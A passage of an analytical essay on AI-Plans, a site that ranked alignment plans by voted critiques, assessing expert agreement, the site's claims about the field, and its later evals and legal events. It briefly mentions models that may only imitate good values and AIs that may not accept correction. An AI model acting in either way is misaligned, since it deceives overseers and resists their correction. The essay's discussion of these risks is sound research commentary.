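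Only Segerie and Soares marked this critique. Segerie gave it 4 and 6 and wanted it to say that the method leaves the most important problems of RLHF unsolved. Soares gave it 2 and called the argument "a plausible guess" without enough depth. Neither mentioned the error about Hawk-Dove, which they could have checked in a game theory textbook. Both judges gave low marks, so the error did little harm here, but on the site a voter who missed it could have raised the critique's score.

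### How often experts agree

Comparing average marks exaggerates the disagreement between judges who prefer the same critiques but differ in strictness. A fairer test is whether two judges who marked the same two critiques preferred the same one. The December results allow 100 such comparisons, after averaging each judge's marks for a critique and leaving out ties. The judges agreed in 64 of them, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

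Park and Soares agreed in 14 of 17 comparisons, though Park's average mark was nearly three times Soares's. Segerie and Soares agreed in only 25 of 45, and Alvin's critique of *Provably Safe Systems* accounts for 11 of their 20 disagreements. The 100 comparisons all involve the same 15 critiques, so a single unusual mark can change the total substantially.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used a similar measure for plans, or at least for short research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

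The expert judges agreed 53% of the time before discussion, which is close to chance, and 49% afterward, so discussion did not increase agreement overall. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a judge had revised a preference after discussion and held it with strong confidence. For the final set of 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale, and estimated agreement at 77%. That estimate covers only cases where one judge was confident and saw a large difference, so it overstates how often experts agree about proposals in general.

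The higher figure for critiques, 64% against 53% for proposals, is only weak support for AI-Plans's premise. The December critiques ranged from a few sentences to several pages, and experts agree more easily about a pair when one is plainly better. The proposals all came from one model, and Baig and colleagues had already filtered out weaker ones. The researchers also worked quickly. One reader in the LessWrong comments on *TASTE* calculated that they had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

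Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of disagreements between researchers to one of them misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. The December judges disagreed for some of the same reasons. The anonymous judge and Tetraspace had different theories of how networks generalise, and Soares and Segerie valued different things in a critique. Breaking a plan into critiques gave the judges smaller pieces to read, but they still had to consider these questions.

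The premise holds for writing critiques, which people with little experience could do in a few days. It holds only partly for judging them, since experts can often tell a careful critique from a poor one. It is weakest for judging how much a flaw matters, which the plan score depends on. Voters on the site were probably less expert than these five judges, and what AI-Plans published about the voting didn't require them to read the plan first.

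Venieri and TheAntithesis had already estimated the importance of their own points on a scale from 0 to 100, and contestants in August had stated their confidence in each vulnerability. AI-Plans could have fixed some of this by asking the judges to rate importance and confidence too. Readers could then have told whether a judge gave a low mark for importance or for accuracy, and whether a 0 came after a glance or an hour's reading.

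## What the ranking was meant to show about the field

AI-Plans wanted the ranking to teach people about the whole field as well as individual plans. In the launch post, *AI-Plans.com*, Kumar suggested that readers could see which kinds of plan had the fewest problems and push for regulation against the worst. In the first funding proposal, AI-Plans added that scientists and engineers could compare companies' plans when deciding where to work. By January 2024, AI-Plans had gone further, writing that the site showed "just how many vulnerabilities there are in all the current alignment plans".

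Greg Colbourn, who supported the January proposal on Manifund, called the site useful for illustrating that there are "basically no viable AI Alignment plans for avoiding doom with short timelines" (that is, if dangerously capable AI arrives within a few years). This perceived lack of viable plans was also Colbourn's reason for wanting a pause in AI development.

Colbourn seems to have believed this already and to have valued the site as a way of persuading others. For someone without that belief to get there from the ranking, four things would have to be true:

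- The list includes the serious plans.
- Each of those plans has a grave flaw that nobody has answered.
- The scores reflect real flaws.
- If a better plan were possible, an open invitation with prizes would have brought it out.

### Coverage and grave flaws

A list of a little over 100 entries could easily have held most of the well-known proposals of 2023. Comparing it with an independent index such as *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, whose compilers tried to link every active agenda they could find, would test this. But a claim about all plans fails if the list omits one good plan, and no public index can include plans that laboratories keep private. Ruby's example of a proposal that made sense only after hours of conversation is another kind of gap. Scores from January 2024 also cannot justify dismissing a plan published in 2026.

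Every plan makes assumptions, so some flaw is easy to find in any of them. Colbourn's conclusion holds only if each plan has flaws that would make it fail and that nobody can repair in time, but the site didn't record how serious a flaw was or how long a repair might take. With so few critiques per plan, many entries can't have been examined thoroughly.

Whether a flaw is fatal also depends on how many attempts people get. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who finds alignment less difficult than people had feared, since "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Garriga-Alonso argues that no single model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far followed smoothly from earlier ones. If so, a plan with serious vulnerabilities could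 still succeed, because its users would find and fix the problems. The same vulnerabilities would be much worse if one failure could be final. Voters on AI-Plans had no way to say which situation they were assuming.

The best support for Colbourn on this point comes from outside the site. Nate Soares, later one of the December judges, had already reviewed a series of research proposals in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He objected to a proposal to build AI that tells the truth because "truth" is abstract and far removed from anything an AI directly observes, so training may not produce an AI that keeps pursuing it as its abilities grow. Even if training did, people would still need to make the AI accept correction. This kind of objection applies to many plans at once. If Soares is right, a reader can reject those plans without looking at the votes, but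 assessing his argument is as hard as assessing the plans.

### One plan above zero

Scott Wofford, who works on keeping AI systems under control, noted on the EA Forum that only one plan had a score above zero. Wofford took this as evidence that the community offers great critiques but few replacements, and suggested either improving the site's interface or keeping a shared plan that critics would have to fix or improve on.

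Another possible explanation is that hardly anyone voted. If critiques start at zero, a plan whose critiques have no votes scores zero, just like a plan with no critiques. Wofford counted these plans together with any that voters had pushed below zero. Most scores should be exactly zero if few people voted, and negative if critics had examined the plans and found them wanting, but Wofford didn't say how many were zero and how many were negative.

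A shortage of votes would have to be extreme to explain on its own why only one plan scored above zero. If 60 plans each had one critique with one upvote, and half of those critiques were strengths, about 30 plans would score above zero. Only one did, so either almost no critiques had votes or vulnerabilities heavily outweighed strengths. Both are plausible on a site with so few critiques.

A surplus of vulnerabilities would not show that the plans were bad, either. In a later note about comments on LessWrong, Kumar wrote that it is easier to add something new by disagreeing with a post than by agreeing with it. Kumar thought that good posts therefore attract weak objections or little response. One reader disputed this, reporting that more than half of a sample of their own top-voted comments added to a post without really disagreeing. But if Kumar was right, a sound plan's score on AI-Plans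 could easily have stayed at or below zero.

Better voting would have helped only partly, because expert judges disagreed about which flaws mattered and the formula had its own faults. Zero was also never a pass mark, so a hopeless plan could have a positive score and the best available plan could have a negative one.

### Was there money on the table?

In its first funding proposal, AI-Plans argued that monthly prizes would put "money on the table" for anyone who could write a plan with fewer problems. If nobody took the money, the lack of a good plan would be some evidence that the problem was hard. This is a reasonable rough argument if the money exists, the right people know about it, and there is enough of it to justify the work.

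AI-Plans probably never paid the monthly prizes. At the time of the launch post, Kumar still needed the funds, a lawyer to write the terms, and a secure way to store and distribute the money. All the prize money on record went to critics. A group called AI Safety Strategy gave $500 for the first Critique-a-Thon. A private donor later gave the team about $5,000, of which $2,000 went to prizes for the second and third contests. The advertised prizes for those two contests also total $2,000, so none of that money was left for people who wrote plans. In January 2024, AI-Plans described badges and a leaderboard as the users' incentives, and asked for money to pay the team and hold more Critique-a-Thons.

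A small monthly prize wouldn't have been much of a test, because anyone who could solve alignment already had better reasons to publish the solution, including their career, their reputation and their own safety. No one has published a widely accepted solution despite those incentives, which is some evidence that the problem is hard, but that evidence was available before AI-Plans existed.

### The same verdict without the votes

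After reading more than 120 alignment plans, Kumar concluded that most of them don't address the hard part of alignment. Colbourn had said that the plans wouldn't work, but Kumar's criticism was that most had a different aim. Such a plan could achieve its aim and still be no use against the danger Colbourn had in mind.

Kumar didn't list which plans had tried, and the number depends on what counts as trying. In another note, Kumar asked whether the crux of the hard part was a "flawless" method of keeping an AI pointed at good things, which seemed to need a mathematical proof. By that standard, almost all experimental work would count as not trying. Kumar also announced a research fellowship on the hard part in the same note as the verdict, which doesn't make the verdict wrong but means it also served to promote the fellowship.

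Two writers who did not use the scores also concluded that there was no plan. A newcomer to AI safety, posting on the EA Forum apparently in 2025, asked about 30 people in the field what the overall plan was and found no consensus. The newcomer's main worry was that even if one laboratory solved alignment, nobody had worked out how to make every other developer adopt the solution. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander likewise wrote that nobody had a plan for powerful AI. He presented one by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as a baseline that other proposals should have to beat. Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly monitor AI chips, hold AI at about the level of the best human experts, and spend roughly ten years using those systems to solve alignment.

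Both writers were looking for a strategy that governments and the field could follow. But Kumar was looking for a technical method, which Plan A largely leaves for the AIs to research later. Their agreement therefore supports Colbourn less than it first seems to, because a good strategy and a technical method could each exist without the other.

Even if no existing plan is viable, it doesn't follow that a pause is the answer. A pause is itself a plan, and the newcomer on the EA Forum pointed out an obvious vulnerability in it, that its supporters hadn't shown how to enforce it internationally. Astral Codex Ten adds that a long delay gives agreements time to collapse and hidden projects time to catch up. Colbourn could reply that a pause only has to be better than carrying on without a plan. That standard is fair, but applying it means comparing two courses of action, and AI-Plans users voted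 on critiques of one plan at a time.

### How much people used the site

The argument from the ranking also depends on researchers having visited the site. If few did, the absence of a better plan there is weak evidence that researchers couldn't produce one.

Austin Chen had turned down the first proposal because of the cold-start problem, but might have reconsidered if the site had "hundreds of users, or a few very passionate users". Of the four interested researchers in Kumar's reply, one had joined the team and another had asked Kumar to post a plan for them. Kumar also named Tom Everitt of DeepMind, Dan Hendrycks of xAI and Roman Yampolskiy as interested. This was a good response to a few days of outreach. It arguably met the second half of Chen's condition, though researchers who liked the idea of the site might not come back to vote.

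The contests probably supplied much of the activity. *AI-Plans.com*, the team's autumn 2023 proposal, reports more than 110 submissions to the first two Critique-a-Thons, which offered cash prizes. If the team had posted most of them, they made up as much as about three-quarters of the 150 or so critiques on the site in January 2024, even before counting the December entries.

Chen approved the January 2024 proposal, citing progress in things such as the site's design. Chen also liked some of the December judges but didn't mention user numbers. Kumar's Manifund page lists donations of $5,000 and $370 for the project, a little over a quarter of the $20,000 the team wanted for development and further contests.

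AI-Plans feared that someone rich and incautious would build a superintelligence from the top-ranked plan. This was unlikely with so little traffic, but readers could easily draw opposite conclusions from the same page. Colbourn concluded from the list that none of the plans would work. Another reader might take first place as a recommendation, because a ranking has a first place even when every entry is bad. A minimum standard, with a notice that no plan had yet met it, would have made Colbourn's point more clearly and reduced this risk.

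### From ranking plans to testing methods

In 2025 AI-Plans turned to events about evaluations, or "evals", which are tests of how an AI system behaves. It held a hackathon from 25 January to 2 February. The announcement, *Join the AI Alignment Evals Hackathon*, explained that a model trained on examples of good values may learn some version of them, but researchers can't easily tell whether it holds those values or only imitates them. A second hackathon ran from 26 April to 3 May, and the event page, *AI Alignment Evals Hackathon* (2025), lists 159 attendees. One team developed its project into a paper that was accepted by a workshop at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

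AI-Plans scheduled its next event, the Moonshot Alignment Program, for 2 August to 6 September 2025. It offered four main tracks in *directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*: the theory of agents, experiments based on that theory, designs inspired by how the brain encodes values, and better ways of training AI on human preferences. Members of small teams would each spend at least ten hours a week testing whether a method generalised.

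The programme went badly. According to Kumar's review, *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, 298 people signed up and about 15 took part. It started two weeks late, mainly because AI-Plans had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants. Kumar had expected to delegate this, but found that nobody else on the team had the necessary combination of technical knowledge, communication skills, time and interest. Custom reviewing software then took several days to fix and was slower than working by hand. Preparing the research guides was much harder than Kumar had expected. AI-Plans ran short of people who could judge, although its original site had depended on judging being easy.

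In a comment under that review, written around the end of 2025 or later, Kumar mentioned thinking of holding more Critique-a-Thons and "reviving the peer review platform". The word "reviving" suggests the platform had largely fallen out of use by then.

Kumar still included ranking in a "meta plan" for solving alignment, set out in an undated note that is probably from 2025. Researchers would keep trying to break alignment tests and replace the ones that failed. They would then train versions of the same model with different methods and see which methods did best on the surviving tests. Finally, theorists would try to explain the results and predict which new methods would do better or worse. Kumar would rank their theories by how few assumptions they made, how accurate their predictions were, and how they scored in peer review. The eventual goal was a clear mathematical proof with as few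 assumptions as possible.

This is a better basis for a ranking than votes alone, because a method would have to perform well in an experiment and a theory could turn out to be wrong. But it covers fewer plans, since nobody can train a model on *Provably Safe Systems* or on Plan A and compare the scores. The ranking would also depend on how good the tests are. One reader objected that a superintelligence would be better at beating them than the researchers who had tried and failed. Kumar agreed, and said the plan was ultimately a tool for getting useful theory done faster. Kumar added that the ranking should consider whether a theory's assumptions were testable, which is close to Ruby's 2023 advice to investigate doubtful assumptions.

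Meanwhile, AI-Plans had begun working with lawyers. On 25 and 26 October 2025 it held a Law-a-thon in London, where lawyers and technical researchers worked in pairs. The organiser who announced it in *AI Safety Law-a-thon* suspected that deals involving the most advanced AI would face far more scrutiny if senior lawyers understood alignment risks. The event page, AI-Plans' *AI Safety Law-a-Thon*, lists 140 attendees. It also lists exercises on contract terms that don't hold under EU law and on products for which several companies share responsibility.

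A later note, undated but probably from 2026, describes courses to help companies' lawyers negotiate with AI developers and sue them. Kumar hoped that legal pressure would make it harder for developers to raise money for training, and that better record-keeping by their customers would help detect early signs of danger. Alignment research would continue occasionally, as "a much lower priority". In another undated note, Kumar wrote that most likely no one would solve alignment within the next two years, and that the field should put its money and talent into buying time. Colbourn had wanted a pause for much the same reason.
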